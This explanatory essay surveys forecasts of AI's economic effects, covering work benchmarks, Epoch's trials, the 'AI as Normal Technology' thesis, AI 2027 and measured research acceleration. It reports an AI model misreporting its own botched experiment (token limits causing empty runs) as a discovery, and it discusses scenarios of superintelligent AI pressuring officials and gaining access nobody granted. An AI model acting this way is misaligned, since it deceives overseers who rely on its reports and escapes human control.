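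AI does much better on OpenAI's own test, GDPval. Experienced professionals in 44 occupations wrote the tasks from their own work, such as drafting a legal brief or a nursing care plan. The average task took them about seven hours. Other professionals in the same occupation then compared the AI's work with a human expert's without knowing which was which. When OpenAI published the test in September 2025, the best model's work was as good as the expert's or better in 48 percent of comparisons. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 71 percent that December, and GPT-5.4 reached 83 percent in March 2026.

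GPT-5.2 scored only 2.5 percent on the Remote Labor Index, which differs from GDPval in several ways that could explain the low score. GDPval's tasks are shorter and mostly involve documents, spreadsheets and slides, which language models handle well, while the Remote Labor Index's freelance projects include a lot of video, sound and three-dimensional design. Kan and colleagues also criticise GDPval for choosing its fields by their share of the economy, since they expect AI's effects to be concentrated in a few fields. In *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, Brand and Burnham (2026) point out that both tests share a weakness, because somebody has already defined each task and gathered what it needs. They expect models with higher scores to be more useful, but they don't think that even very high scores would mean AI could take over a profession.

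Epoch AI tried to get closer to a real job by testing models on its own staff's work. The first test, described in *How close is AI to taking my job?*, used one researcher's tasks, and AI failed all of them. In October 2026, Epoch tested six models on 11 tasks, ranging from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*). Graders used the standards they would apply to an employee, and a score of 100 percent would mean that Epoch could hand over the task. The best two models averaged 65 percent.

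Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) warn in *We tried to automate Epoch* that this does not mean AI is 65 percent of the way to replacing them. The AI's work on every task would have been rejected or sent back for revision if a person had submitted it. In one experiment, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra allowed the models it was testing too few tokens, so 22 percent of the runs returned no answer. It then reported these failures as an important discovery about the models. A careful supervisor would catch this, but only by reading the work closely.

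*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported another round in November, again with six models. Fable 5.2 averaged 82 percent and GPT-6.2 Astra 65 percent, although they scored about the same on Epoch's index of ordinary benchmarks. No model met the employee standard on any task, though two Claude models did as well as a contractor at analysing a data centre. The models tended to reuse existing ideas, settle for their first attempt and miss the most important findings. They also preferred their own work to better work by people, which makes it harder to use one model to check another.

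These results are compatible with a sudden increase later in the amount of usable work AI produces. Suppose a piece of work has to meet 20 requirements, and AI meets each of them independently with the same probability. If that probability is 82 percent, AI meets all 20 only 2 percent of the time. At 95 percent it succeeds 36 percent of the time, and at 99 percent it succeeds 82 percent of the time. These figures are not forecasts, because real mistakes are not independent and some requirements are much harder than others. But they illustrate how steady improvement could produce little usable work for years and then a great deal.

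### Jobs as bundles of tasks

An AI that passed every test of this kind would still not be a drop-in worker, because many of the tasks that make up a job never appear in a written assignment. A bookkeeper knows which client always pays late, notices that an invoice looks odd, and calls the right person about it. The firm can also hold the bookkeeper responsible afterwards. The management professor Ethan Mollick called Fable 5.2 "almost" as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks done on a computer, but he adds in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* (2026) that using a computer is only one task among many in most actual jobs. Likewise, the Epoch researcher whose tasks AI failed in the first trial did not expect to lose his job as soon as AI could do them.

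The usual reply is that agents will acquire the missing abilities as they improve. Aschenbrenner compared the models of 2024 to a clever new employee with only a few minutes of context. He expected them to become far more useful once they could read a company's documents and messages as a new colleague would. Amodei argues more generally in his 2026 essay that when earlier machines left gaps in a job, people filled them and often became more productive. He says AI companies instead look for the gaps, collect tasks that expose them, and train the next model on those tasks.

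There is good evidence for this. Epoch dropped a basic chart-making task from its trial because Anthropic's Fable 5.1 could usually do it acceptably on the first attempt, and Epoch now partly automates that step. Models have also become much better at using computers, a weakness that was on Aschenbrenner's list of handicaps. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* launch page, the model scored 72.6 percent on OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer tasks, and took about 40 minutes per task, compared with 65.7 percent and about 75 minutes for an earlier model.

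The reply works best for skills that developers can turn into training tasks with a recognisable right answer. It is weaker for unwritten knowledge that exists only in one office. An agent might learn this by working there for months, but it would then need time to settle in, as a person does, although the firm could copy it as often as it liked once it had learned. Greater skill also doesn't make an agent accountable. It still can't lose a licence or pay damages, so a person or company has to answer for its work. Whoever is responsible will usually want to check that work, at least until the agent's record is good enough to insure.

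Amodei accepts that some firms will take years to adopt AI, so his prediction about office jobs allows up to five years even though he expects sufficiently capable AI sooner. He thinks, though, that start-ups will either help old firms change or take their customers. This is plausible, since young American factories gained from AI sooner than old ones. But it means giving up part of the original argument, because a firm that succeeds by organising itself around AI is not just putting AI into an existing job as it would a new worker. The delay would then depend on how quickly new firms can grow, find customers and, in fields like medicine or banking, get permission to operate.

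## The 2025 essay "AI as Normal Technology" and its case for slow diffusion

If AI can join a firm as easily as a new employee does, the slow spread of electric motors is a poor guide to its future. "AI as Normal Technology", an essay by Narayanan and Kapoor that the Knight First Amendment Institute published on 15 April 2025, is the best-known argument that AI can't join firms that easily.

Narayanan and Kapoor use the statement "AI is normal technology" as a description, a prediction and a prescription. They describe current AI as a tool that people can control. They predict that this will remain true for the foreseeable future, and that AI will take decades to transform the economy and society. They prescribe treating AI accordingly, without drastic policies. A reader can accept the description but reject the prediction. Someone who accepts both might still want to prepare for faster change,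 since the forecast is only their median outcome and they attach no probabilities to it.

"AI as Normal Technology" describes a world with much more advanced AI than today's and does not try to predict what comes after that. It gives the example of people at the start of the Industrial Revolution, who could usefully have thought about life in an industrial society but could not have predicted computers.

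### Four stages, each with its own speed limit

The argument about speed uses the economists' division into invention, innovation and diffusion, but splits diffusion in two. In early adoption, individuals start using a product and learn what it is good for. In adaptation, firms, professions and laws change to make full use of it. Narayanan's slides for a World Bank talk on the Knight First Amendment Institute essay give an example, a measure and some limits for each stage:

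| Stage | Example | Measure of progress | What limits the speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Methods | Large language models | Benchmarks | Researchers crowding around the same ideas |
| Products | An AI code editor | Studies of how much the product helps its users | Making it reliable |
| Early adoption | Individuals making simple apps with AI | Surveys | Learning, safety |
| Adaptation | Extreme personalisation | Economic statistics | Organisations, laws and norms |

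Speeding up one stage does little to speed up the others. Suppose it takes two years to develop a method, three to turn it into a good product, five for people to learn to use it and twenty for institutions to adapt. If AI made the first two stages instantaneous, the whole process would take 25 years instead of 30.

Narayanan and Kapoor are least sure of the limits on progress in AI methods. In their newsletter, which also carries the Knight First Amendment Institute essay, they write that AI researchers herd around popular ideas and neglect those that might lead to breakthroughs. Computing is also expensive, and some abilities may require data that a system can get only by interacting with people. But they accept that AI research might speed up enormously anyway, and they want early warning if it does. Their forecast that diffusion will take decades depends mostly on the stages after methods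 are developed.

Turning AI models into products takes ordinary software work, which AI developers neglected at first. OpenAI, for example, took six months to release an iPhone app for ChatGPT. Some products take longer because they have to learn in the real world. A self-driving car, unlike a language model that can learn from existing text, has to learn partly by driving, and nobody will let it drive much until it is fairly safe. Developers therefore put a few cars on the road, fixed what went wrong and gradually added more, which took about two decades.

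This limit can be severe. If human drivers have a certain kind of serious accident once every 100 million miles, a company's cars must drive about 300 million miles without such an accident for it to be 95 percent confident that they are no worse than human drivers. A hundred cars that each drive 50,000 miles a year would take about 60 years to cover that distance. Ten thousand cars would take about seven months, but few cities would allow that many without evidence that they were safe.

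Narayanan thinks AI in general must now learn by doing, because developers have already used what it could learn from the internet. The comparison with driving is weaker for computer work. A company can run a million programming tasks in a day without hurting anybody, and automatic tests can quickly check many of the programs.

Governments and companies have long used software to predict what individuals will do, such as whether a defendant will commit another crime. The essay cites about 50 such uses, which Narayanan, Kapoor and colleagues collected for *Against Predictive Optimization*. Most still rely on decades-old statistical methods. The essay attributes the slow adoption of newer methods largely to safety, because it is hard to predict how a complex model will behave outside its tests. Its main example is a tool that Epic, a major US health technology company, released in 2017 to warn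 hospitals about sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool had seemed accurate in development, but it missed two thirds of cases in hospitals.

Even a simple model can fail when people use it somewhere new. The Public Safety Assessment, which helps American judges decide whom to detain before trial, uses data from 1.5 million cases in 300 jurisdictions. In some places that have adopted it, defendants commit new violent crimes less than a tenth as often as in those data. If the rate is 5 percent in the data and 0.5 percent in a county, a defendant there who seems to have a 20 percent risk really has a risk of about 2 percent, assuming the same facts about a defendant are equally informative in both.

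These examples are better evidence for caution than for the forecast of slow diffusion. Hospitals and courts adopted the tools before researchers found the problems, which shows that people can adopt bad software too soon. *Against Predictive Optimization* argues that nobody can predict social outcomes accurately, with or without machine learning. Old statistical methods may therefore remain in use because newer ones hardly improve the predictions. If that is the reason, a court's failure to buy newer ones is weak evidence about how long it would wait for AI that did its work much better.

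The essay's example of adaptation is the factory whose owner had to rebuild it around electric motors. Narayanan and Kapoor's later *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* adds a harder case, air traffic control, which still uses mid-twentieth-century technology although everyone can see the drawbacks of the delay. A factory owner could decide alone to rebuild, but modernising air traffic control takes agreement among many organisations. The guide therefore treats this kind of change as much less predictable than the habits of individual users.

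AI may also speed up parts of a job that aren't causing the delay. The guide argues that earlier software has already made many routine steps quick, and that the slow steps that remain often depend on regulation. In a legal dispute, competition can offset the time saved. If both sides can write twice as many motions, the court has more to read and may not decide any sooner.

AI companies have started to help customers adopt AI. OpenAI sends engineers to work with firms such as the tractor maker John Deere, and directly with farmers, on uses like pesticide advice. The Detroit Edison Company did much the same for factories. Such help can shorten the delay, but it still requires people to visit customers.

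### Why a capable system can be a poor product

Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish capability from reliability. An AI travel agent that books the right destination nine times out of ten is capable but not reliable, and few travellers would accept it. An advertising system with the same error rate might be very profitable, because it only has to beat the previous system. They think the techniques that get a system to 90 percent are unlikely to get it to 100.

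One obvious remedy is to let the system try repeatedly until a checker accepts an answer. Suppose each attempt is right with probability p, and the checker accepts every right answer but also a fraction f of wrong ones. Then

share of accepted answers that are right = p / (p + (1 − p)f).

Suppose a checker accepts every right answer and a tenth of the wrong ones. If half of all attempts are right, 91 percent of accepted answers are right. On a harder task, where only a tenth of attempts are right, the share falls to 53 percent. More attempts make it more likely that the checker will accept something, but they don't change the chance that an accepted answer is right. Narayanan and Kapoor tested repeated attempts on programming tasks in *Inference Scaling fLaws* (2024). With a slightly imperfect checker, performance often peaked after about ten attempts and then declined.

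A perfect checker removes this problem. Software that checks mathematical proofs accepts no wrong ones, so a system that usually fails can still produce reliable theorems if it tries often enough. No comparable program can confirm that a holiday suits the traveller or that a report includes the important point. This difference helps explain how AI can be excellent at mathematics and still unreliable at jobs that look easier.

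People can check the work instead, but the promise of a human check may mean little. *The bait and switch behind AI risk prediction tools*, an earlier article in the same newsletter, describes vendors who promise to fully automate a job and then, when critics find faults, point to fine print against relying on the tool alone. Officials who defended one such tool said a person always made the final decision, but did not answer when asked how often that person overruled it.

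Benchmarks usually measure capability, often on the wrong tasks. GPT-4 reportedly scored among the top 10 percent of test-takers on the American bar exam. According to the Knight First Amendment Institute essay, this reveals "remarkably little about AI’s ability to practice law", because the exam rewards memorised knowledge, which language models are best at. Narayanan's slides distinguish legal work that requires judgement, such as constructing an argument, from information processing, such as searching and summarising documents, which is much easier to test.

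In Epoch AI's trials on its own work, the best model earned high marks without meeting the employee standard on any task, which supports the distinction between capability and reliability. But scores on the Remote Labor Index rose sharply within a year, so AI is improving at realistic work as well as at exams, though its scores on realistic work started much lower.

### Power instead of intelligence

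Narayanan and Kapoor think AI's power matters more than its intelligence, the usual starting point for forecasts of a rapid takeoff. They define power as the ability to change one's environment. Unlike its capabilities, a system's power depends on what people allow it to do. They use this distinction to criticise Amodei's definition of powerful AI, which includes both capabilities, such as proving theorems and writing good novels, and powers that people can decide whether to grant, such as ordering materials and directing experiments.

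Narayanan and Kapoor apply the same reasoning to the claim that AI will soon outperform people at most jobs. A medical researcher has to run experiments on patients, and society shouldn't and won't let AI run large ones by itself, so AI can't do the whole job, however capable it becomes. They conclude that no laboratory test can show whether AI outperforms people at work, because the answer depends partly on how society organises the work.

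The distinction between capability and power is useful, but more capability can lead to more power. Customers tend to give more access to a system that makes better use of it, which was Gwern's reason for expecting tools to become agents. A system that is good enough at hacking may also gain access that nobody meant to give it. In their argument about risk, Narayanan and Kapoor reply that businesses have strong reasons to keep AI under supervision.

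"AI as Normal Technology" counts the tools people use as part of human ability. A modern team's skill at forecasting elections depends on polls, computers and training as well as biology. AI is another such tool, so the essay compares AI working alone with people working with AI, and rejects the usual idea of superintelligence as incoherent. Narayanan's slides give different reasons why people fall short of perfection. In chess, people can't calculate enough, but a computer can. In medical research, they mostly lack knowledge, which more calculation may not supply. In writing, the limits are intrinsic to the task. The essay assumes that few important tasks resemble chess.

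This leads to two predictions that people can test. Narayanan and Kapoor expect that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people, especially teams with simple software, at forecasting geopolitical events or at persuading people to act against their own interests. Some of what decides an election is unknowable in advance, and they think good teams already predict most of the rest. (The blogger Scott Alexander objected that evolution had no reason to bring human forecasting close to its limit, and they answered that this ignores the tools.)

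The essay's comparison between people using AI and AI alone obscures a reason for doubt. In advanced chess, the human partners eventually did little but add mistakes. People using AI can always match AI alone if they know when not to intervene, but a person who never intervenes no longer contributes any ability.

The essay predicts that a growing share of people's work will be deciding what AI should do and checking how it does it. Narayanan cites radiology as a warning against forecasts based only on capability. In 2016 the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said that hospitals should stop training radiologists because AI would surpass them within five years. Forecasters now expect the profession to grow for decades. Narayanan says this does not seem to be because radiologists are better than AI at any identified skill, and he suggests that a job may be more than a bundle of tasks.

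### The 2025 restatement

In their September 2025 guide, Narayanan and Kapoor reduce the thesis to a causal chain. Many steps lie between an improvement in AI's capabilities and its effects on society, and both benefits and harms arise when people deploy AI, so people have many opportunities to influence the outcome. Narayanan and Kapoor call this a very weak claim, almost a tautology to many readers, and suggest that anyone who accepts it already accepts the thesis.

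The guide also distinguishes deployment from diffusion. A company can offer a new model to hundreds of millions of people overnight, but diffusion depends on who uses it, for how long and for what. Almost a year after ChatGPT first offered models that reason at length before answering, fewer than 1 percent of its users chose them on any given day.

Narayanan and Kapoor concede in the guide that instant deployment has changed how people experience adoption. In the 1990s, people had years to get used to the internet before they could afford a computer and a connection. Now they have to decide whether to use each new AI feature as soon as they hear of it. Narayanan and Kapoor think this makes adoption feel dramatically faster when it is probably only slightly faster.

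Some readers were disappointed by GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, and so found Narayanan and Kapoor's view more convincing. The pair told them this was a mistake. Their forecast assumes that capabilities may keep improving quickly, so one weak model doesn't support it and a breakthrough doesn't refute it.

However, a person could agree with every step in the causal chain and still expect AI to go through all of them in eight years. The restatement is easy to accept because it contains no dates. The forecast of decades comes from the history of electricity, computers and the internet.

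AI spreads at different speeds in different industries. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), AI coding assistants became widespread among programmers within one to four years of release. Medical AI that matches doctors' diagnoses in research often needs another three to five years for approval, integration and training before hospitals use it widely. Experts expect the use of self-driving vehicles to remain limited in 2030. The delays for coding assistants and medical AI are much shorter than those for electricity, but they cover only the time until many people use a product. Reorganising a hospital around medical AI could take far longer.

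The disagreement is mainly about whether better AI shortens the later stages. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes one side as holding that regulation, liability and reorganisation will delay adoption however capable AI becomes. The other side expects AI that can learn on the job to solve many of the problems of its own deployment. It is plausible that better AI won't shorten a waiting period set by law, but much less plausible that it won't shorten the time spent on learning, since a better product often needs less explanation. In the earlier example, if AI made methods and products instantly, cut learning from five years to one and halved the twenty years of adaptation, the total would fall from 30 years to 11. Narayanan and Kapoor admit in a footnote that they are more likely to be wrong if AI becomes able to improve itself.

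### The quarrel over "normal"

Many readers who liked the argument disliked the word "normal". Narayanan and Kapoor would ideally have called the essay "AI as Technology", but they doubted that this title would signal an alternative to the belief that AI is exceptional. In the magazine Prospect, the media scholar Ethan Zuckerman wrote that he was deeply sympathetic to the essay but worried that "normal" implies AI will behave in understandable ways, as earlier technologies did. Narayanan and Kapoor answer in their guide that the social effects of cars and social media were unpredictable too, and that few observers foresaw how chatbots would affect some users' mental health.

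The legal scholar Paul Ohm liked the phrase "AI as normal technology" for reasons that have little to do with forecasting. In his June 2026 review for Jotwell, he called it a catchphrase worthy of a bumper sticker and predicted "constructive misinterpretation". People who worry about biased algorithms, campus librarians who object to AI and state legislators can all use it to argue for ordinary politics and lawmaking, whether or not they agree with the essay's details. Ohm wanted more in the essay about how AI strengthens companies that are already too powerful.

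He also thinks the phrase puts the burden of proof on those who say that AI will be unlike anything before it. That is a reasonable starting point, but a slogan can't establish that the relevant features of AI are ordinary. *ai is not normal technology*, a critique from 2026, objects that gradual effects at first would not show that AI is continuous with past technologies. The objection is sound, since people took up farming gradually and it changed human life more than electricity did.

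The writer Audrey Watters (2026), in *Refusing "Normal Technology"*, rejected the word "normal" even though she thinks that people who predict superintelligence vastly exaggerate what AI can do. She thinks calling AI normal makes it part of a story in which technology inevitably brings progress. She cites the historian David Noble, who argued that engineers in post-war America shaped automation to suit the corporations and government agencies they depended on. Watters wants people to ask who has power over a technology, and to remember that they can refuse it.

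She points out that Narayanan and Kapoor had published a book called *AI Snake Oil* only the year before, and asks what changed. Their views changed less than she suggests, because in the book they most harshly criticised software that was supposed to predict people's behaviour, and they were already optimistic about language models. They also reject technological determinism in the essay, so they agree with her that people can choose. Her criticism is more convincing as a point about emphasis. In his slides, Narayanan advises governments to promote diffusion, and someone who begins with that aim will tend to treat a school's reluctance to use AI as an obstacle before asking whether the school is right.

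### AI as a social technology

In *AI as Social Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in May 2026, the political scientist Henry Farrell and the statistician Cosma Shalizi instead describe AI as a social technology. They use the term to mean a systematic way of reorganising relationships among people. Markets, bureaucracies and democracy are earlier examples. A language model connects its users with the people who wrote the text it learned from, although the users seem to be dealing only with a machine.

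Farrell and Shalizi think language models condense written culture in a way comparable to markets and bureaucracies. A market price condenses what many buyers and sellers know into a number that a stranger can use, and a bureaucracy condenses people's circumstances into categories on a form. All of these systems are useful partly because they leave things out, but they can harm people whose situation doesn't fit the simplified version.

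Farrell and Shalizi also reject the idea of a coming singularity, because they think it began two centuries ago with the Industrial Revolution and has been much messier than anyone could have predicted. Farrell's earlier newsletter essay, *Understanding AI as a social technology*, uses this history to explain why technologies spread slowly. Using them well can require profound social changes, and people fight over which changes to make and who should benefit. A hospital may delay an AI system because its staff need training, but also because doctors and managers disagree about who will control the work, a dispute that better software or more training would not settle.

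This improves on the essay's last stage, where "organisational change" can sound like a technical task that takes a fixed number of years. But it doesn't lead to a better forecast, because political struggles can end suddenly or drag on. Farrell and Shalizi say the consequences are impossible to predict, and they want social scientists to study them as they happen.

Farrell and Shalizi are less persuasive when they call it a category error to see large models as developing into self-motivated agents. AI agents can now order equipment and run programs for days, which a library cannot do. Farrell and Shalizi could reply that markets and bureaucracies also act on the world constantly, without anything like a person's motives. But people have often found markets and bureaucracies hard to control too, so a system without its own motives is not necessarily safe.

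## AI 2027 and the dispute over self-improving AI, 2025 to 2026

In April 2025, the same month Narayanan and Kapoor published their essay, a small group called the AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI far surpasses people by early 2028. Its authors include former OpenAI employee Daniel Kokotajlo, forecaster Eli Lifland and blogger Scott Alexander. Both texts found many more readers than their authors had expected, and people began to treat them as the slow and fast views of AI. Alexander calls that description "pretty close" in his reply to the essay, the AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*.

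Narayanan and Kapoor like the pairing with *AI 2027* less. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* notes that their essay compares AI to electricity in its second sentence, and argues that only people in Silicon Valley could find this sceptical. They also doubt that anyone can take a middle position, because the two texts disagree fundamentally about how technology changes society, and they expect that if they are wrong, they will be completely wrong.

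### How the scenario works

As Alexander summarizes the scenario in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, AI agents improve gradually through 2025 and 2026. In 2027 they become good enough at programming to speed up AI research substantially, which produces better agents that speed it up further. AI passes the human level around the middle of that year and reaches superintelligence by early 2028. The scenario is a version of I. J. Good's intelligence explosion in which a company's many AI agents take the place of a single machine.

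Most of the process happens inside a few AI laboratories, so it doesn't have to wait for hospitals or factories to reorganise. Obstacles outside the laboratories matter only later, and Alexander argues that by then the laboratories can use superintelligence to overcome them, for example by influencing officials to cut red tape. The other important users in the scenario are governments and armed forces.

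Lifland explains in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that the scenario's timing was close to Kokotajlo's median when the team began writing, and that adding detail makes any scenario less likely to come true. The year in the title was therefore never a confident prediction, and by publication Kokotajlo's median had moved to 2028. The table shows when he and Lifland expected AI to match top human experts at nearly all cognitive work. The April 2026 dates are approximate.

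| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| April 2026 | mid-2029 | mid-2033 |

The forecasts moved later during 2025, towards the more cautious dates of FutureSearch, a forecasting company that had studied the scenario. They then moved earlier when coding agents improved faster than the AI Futures Project expected, as its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) explains. In November 2026 they moved much earlier, based on new evidence from Anthropic.

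The team also compared its predictions with events. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimated that measurable progress in 2025 had run at about 65 percent of the scenario's pace, and they later raised this to 75 percent. By August 2026, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) put the figure at 70 to 90 percent, depending on the measures, in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*. This is a good record for a scenario that many people dismissed as science fiction.

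AI 2027 was less accurate about politics and public opinion. China had not combined its AI projects as the scenario predicted, and the largest error was about how much public attention AI would get. Kokotajlo's 2021 forecast of 2026 had a similar weakness. Narayanan and Kapoor call its technical predictions "eerily accurate", but say Kokotajlo conceded that its social predictions were mostly in the wrong direction. This supports their view that nobody can predict AI's social effects from its capabilities, though those effects could still happen fast.

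### Alexander's reply

Alexander argues that Narayanan and Kapoor studied the most cautious users, such as courts and hospitals buying official software, when the boldest users will set the pace of adoption. He cites a study in which 76 percent of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, and another in which the share of legal professionals using AI rose from 19 to 79 percent in a year. Most of these users did not wait for an institution to buy software. He thinks this was possible because AI is general and somewhat like a person, so a lawyer can consult it as easily as they would consult a paralegal.

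Alexander's argument is a good answer to the claim that fear of mistakes will keep people from using AI, but a weaker one to the claim that reorganisation takes decades. A doctor who checks a treatment plan with a chatbot may make fewer errors, but the hospital still has the same wards, rules and waiting lists. In the essay's terms, Alexander has shown that early adoption is rapid but only assumed that adaptation will follow.

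The boldest users of AI matter much more inside AI laboratories than elsewhere. Laboratories face little regulation, know how to use AI and can try a new model before anyone else. If AI research can improve itself, only these few users need to adopt AI quickly. The slow spread of electricity among thousands of factory owners is therefore a poor guide to how fast the laboratories will change.

Alexander also disputes the essay's example of self-driving cars, which took about two decades to develop because they had to learn on real roads. Because teenagers learn to drive in a few months, he concludes that the delay came from how inefficiently current AI learns from data, and he sees no reason why that inefficiency should last. But showing that a car is safe is a separate problem from teaching it to drive. Even a car that learned in an afternoon would need millions of miles of testing, unless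 regulators had some other reason to trust it. Regulators trust teenagers after a short test partly because they have long experience of human drivers.

Narayanan and Kapoor had predicted that automated AI research would increase gradually, with no single moment at which self-improvement begins. Alexander agrees, because his team's model contains no sudden jumps either. But he argues that change can be continuous and still dangerously fast, and compares it to the face of Mount Everest, which is continuous but which "you still wouldn’t want to ski down".

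A simple model shows what he means. Let P be the progress made so far, counted in years of work at the old pace, and suppose that each such year of progress doubles the pace of research. Then

time needed to reach P = (1 − 2^(−P)) / ln 2 years.

Progress that used to take a year takes about nine months at first, then about four months, then about two. Ten years' worth of progress takes less than eighteen months, and the curve is smooth throughout. But if a shortage of computing power or data limits the pace to three times its old level, the same progress takes almost four years. Whether something limits the speed of progress therefore matters much more than whether progress is gradual.

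### Obstacles that better design might not remove

Narayanan and Kapoor did not answer Alexander point by point, because they thought he had misunderstood their disagreement. He thinks the main question is whether AI will improve itself. They hardly discussed self-improvement in the essay because they don't think it would lead to superintelligence. In their view, the outside obstacles to building and deploying powerful AI would remain, since better technical design can't remove them. They also think AI research is nowhere near full automation.

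*AI 2027* could be right about AI research but wrong about its effects. Even if AI automates all of AI research and neither computing nor data slows it down, the economy will look much the same for years if hospitals, courts and power companies change at their usual speed, however capable the AI becomes. The scenario's larger conclusion therefore depends on superintelligence overcoming people who obstruct it. This part of the scenario has the least evidence, since nobody has observed anything similar.

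Narayanan and Kapoor need those obstacles to hold however capable AI becomes. Some probably would, since no improvement in an AI's design makes a five-year drug trial finish in one year. But people choose many of the rules that require such trials, and an AI could help a company campaign against them or discover a quicker test that regulators are willing to accept. In either case, the AI's abilities would help remove an obstacle that lies outside the system. Their conclusion therefore needs a further premise, that AI will not be much better than people at influencing what others do.

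### Forecasting and persuasion

That adds importance to the essay's prediction that AI will not clearly beat trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests. Alexander disputes this and the matching prediction about geopolitical forecasting, because he sees no reason for the limit to lie at the level of today's best people. He suggests that someone in 1980 might have placed the limit of forecasting at the level of professional pundits. The psychologist Philip Tetlock later identified "superforecasters" who outperformed them, and improved methods of combining forecasts brought further gains.

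Narayanan and Kapoor accept that the limit moves as people get better polls and tools, but they don't think an AI's extra computation would add much.

The usual way of scoring forecasts makes this claim more precise. The Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. If the best possible estimate is p and the forecaster says q, then

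expected score = p(1 − p) + (p − q)².

Nobody can remove the first term without new information. Suppose a candidate has a 70 percent chance of winning on the best reading of the evidence. A perfect forecaster scores 0.21 on average, and one who says 60 percent scores 0.22, which is only slightly worse. If somebody then finds information that splits such races equally into those with a 90 percent chance and those with a 50 percent chance, the best average score falls to 0.17. An AI could therefore gain much more by finding evidence that people had missed than by calculating better from the same evidence.

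Small differences are also hard to detect. If an AI beats a human team by 0.01 on average, and the difference typically varies by 0.15 from one question to the next, researchers need about 860 independent questions to tell its lead from luck. One round of elections can't supply that many, partly because the same polling error affects many races at once. The prediction also has no deadline and no threshold for a meaningful lead, so the two sides could easily disagree about whether it had failed.

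The prediction about persuasion is even harder to test. An experiment in which a chatbot changes people's minds about a tax is not enough, because their new view may not be against their interests. A closer test would have an AI and trained persuaders each try to talk people out of money in a game. Even a tie could matter outside the laboratory, because ChatGPT was already having a few hundred million conversations a day in 2025, far more than any team of persuaders could manage.

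### What both teams agreed on

At a workshop in July 2025, members of both teams looked for strong disagreements about the near future and, to their surprise, found few. The AI researcher Nicholas Carlini then brought them together to write *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, which Asterisk published that November.

Both sides agreed that AI is a normal technology until the arrival of "strong AGI", meaning AI that can learn, adapt, work alone and cooperate at least as well as top people. Before then, people whose tasks AI takes over can usually move to other tasks, and automating part of AI research speeds up the research as a whole only moderately. Both sides also agreed that strong AGI would not be a normal technology if somebody built and deployed it within a decade. Narayanan and Kapoor don't expect this, because they think such a system would have to learn from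 the real world and not just in a laboratory. But they made a real concession by naming an event that would show their framework had failed.

Both teams want AI companies to disclose more about their models and safety measures, and governments to hire people who can understand them. Both say a secret intelligence explosion would be dangerous. They also accept that nobody has solved the problem of making AI behave as people intend.

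Several of their predictions have dates:

- **By 2027 or 2028**, AI might match or beat experts on every capability benchmark in the technical reports for GPT-5, Claude 4 and Gemini 2.5. Narayanan and Kapoor added that this would not make it easy to automate the underlying jobs. Epoch AI's trial on its own staff's work supports them so far.
- **At the end of 2029**, it would not greatly surprise either team if AI still failed to book a flight reliably on an ordinary website. Nobody can check this yet.
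- **In early 2029**, the world will probably look much as it did in 2025, without strong AGI and with AI unable to discover new science independently. This already looks doubtful for mathematics, where AI systems have found proofs that had escaped people for decades, although people usually chose the problems.

The agreement about strong AGI lasted about a year. In November 2025, the *AI 2027* team thought, "though only barely", that it would probably not arrive before 2029. In November 2026, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) gave a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI able to automate all office work would arrive before 2028, assuming that nobody deliberately slows its development.

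### How much AI speeds up AI research

Their main reason was a report on Anthropic, but other laboratories also describe a rising share of automated work. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports OpenAI's claim that its agents complete 46 percent of research tasks lasting two to four hours without help. The agents do well at monitoring training runs but fail about 75 percent of complex programming tasks involving the software that runs finished models. Some researchers use up to $23,000 worth of coding agents a day. OpenAI still describes people as central to the work.

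A share of tasks does not measure how much faster research has become, so companies also survey their staff. Lifland and colleagues report that Anthropic employees' answers implied AI had made programming 1.25 times as fast at first and 4 times as fast seven months later. But people are poor judges of how much time a tool saves them. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reviewed one of Anthropic's risk reports in May and found that the company's staff survey provided little evidence about risk, partly because of its small sample and how it framed the questions.

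METR staff then spent eleven weeks at Anthropic trying to measure the acceleration, conducting about fifteen interviews and studying internal data. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), they estimated that Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as from March 2024 to October 2025, on a combined index of benchmarks. The 95 percent confidence interval runs from 1.5 to 2.8. METR guessed that AI caused perhaps 80 percent of the acceleration. That is about 0.7 of the 0.9 increase, so AI alone would have raised the pace to about 1.7 times its old level.

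Lifland and colleagues calculate that this is five months ahead of *AI 2027*. Less than three months earlier, under even the most aggressive version of their model, its probability was below 4 percent. They now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027. They define this roughly as the point at which a company would prefer automated researchers alone to the world's best human researchers without AI. Their extrapolations range from February 2027 to mid-2028.

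These methods are less independent than they look, because most of them rely on METR's estimate or on figures from Anthropic. METR's estimate also varies widely with reasonable choices of method, from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers lowers it to 1.4. At 1.4, the same calculation attributes a pace of only about 1.3 to AI. Some acceleration may also come from a single change in how companies build models. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures and attributed it to models that reason at length before answering.

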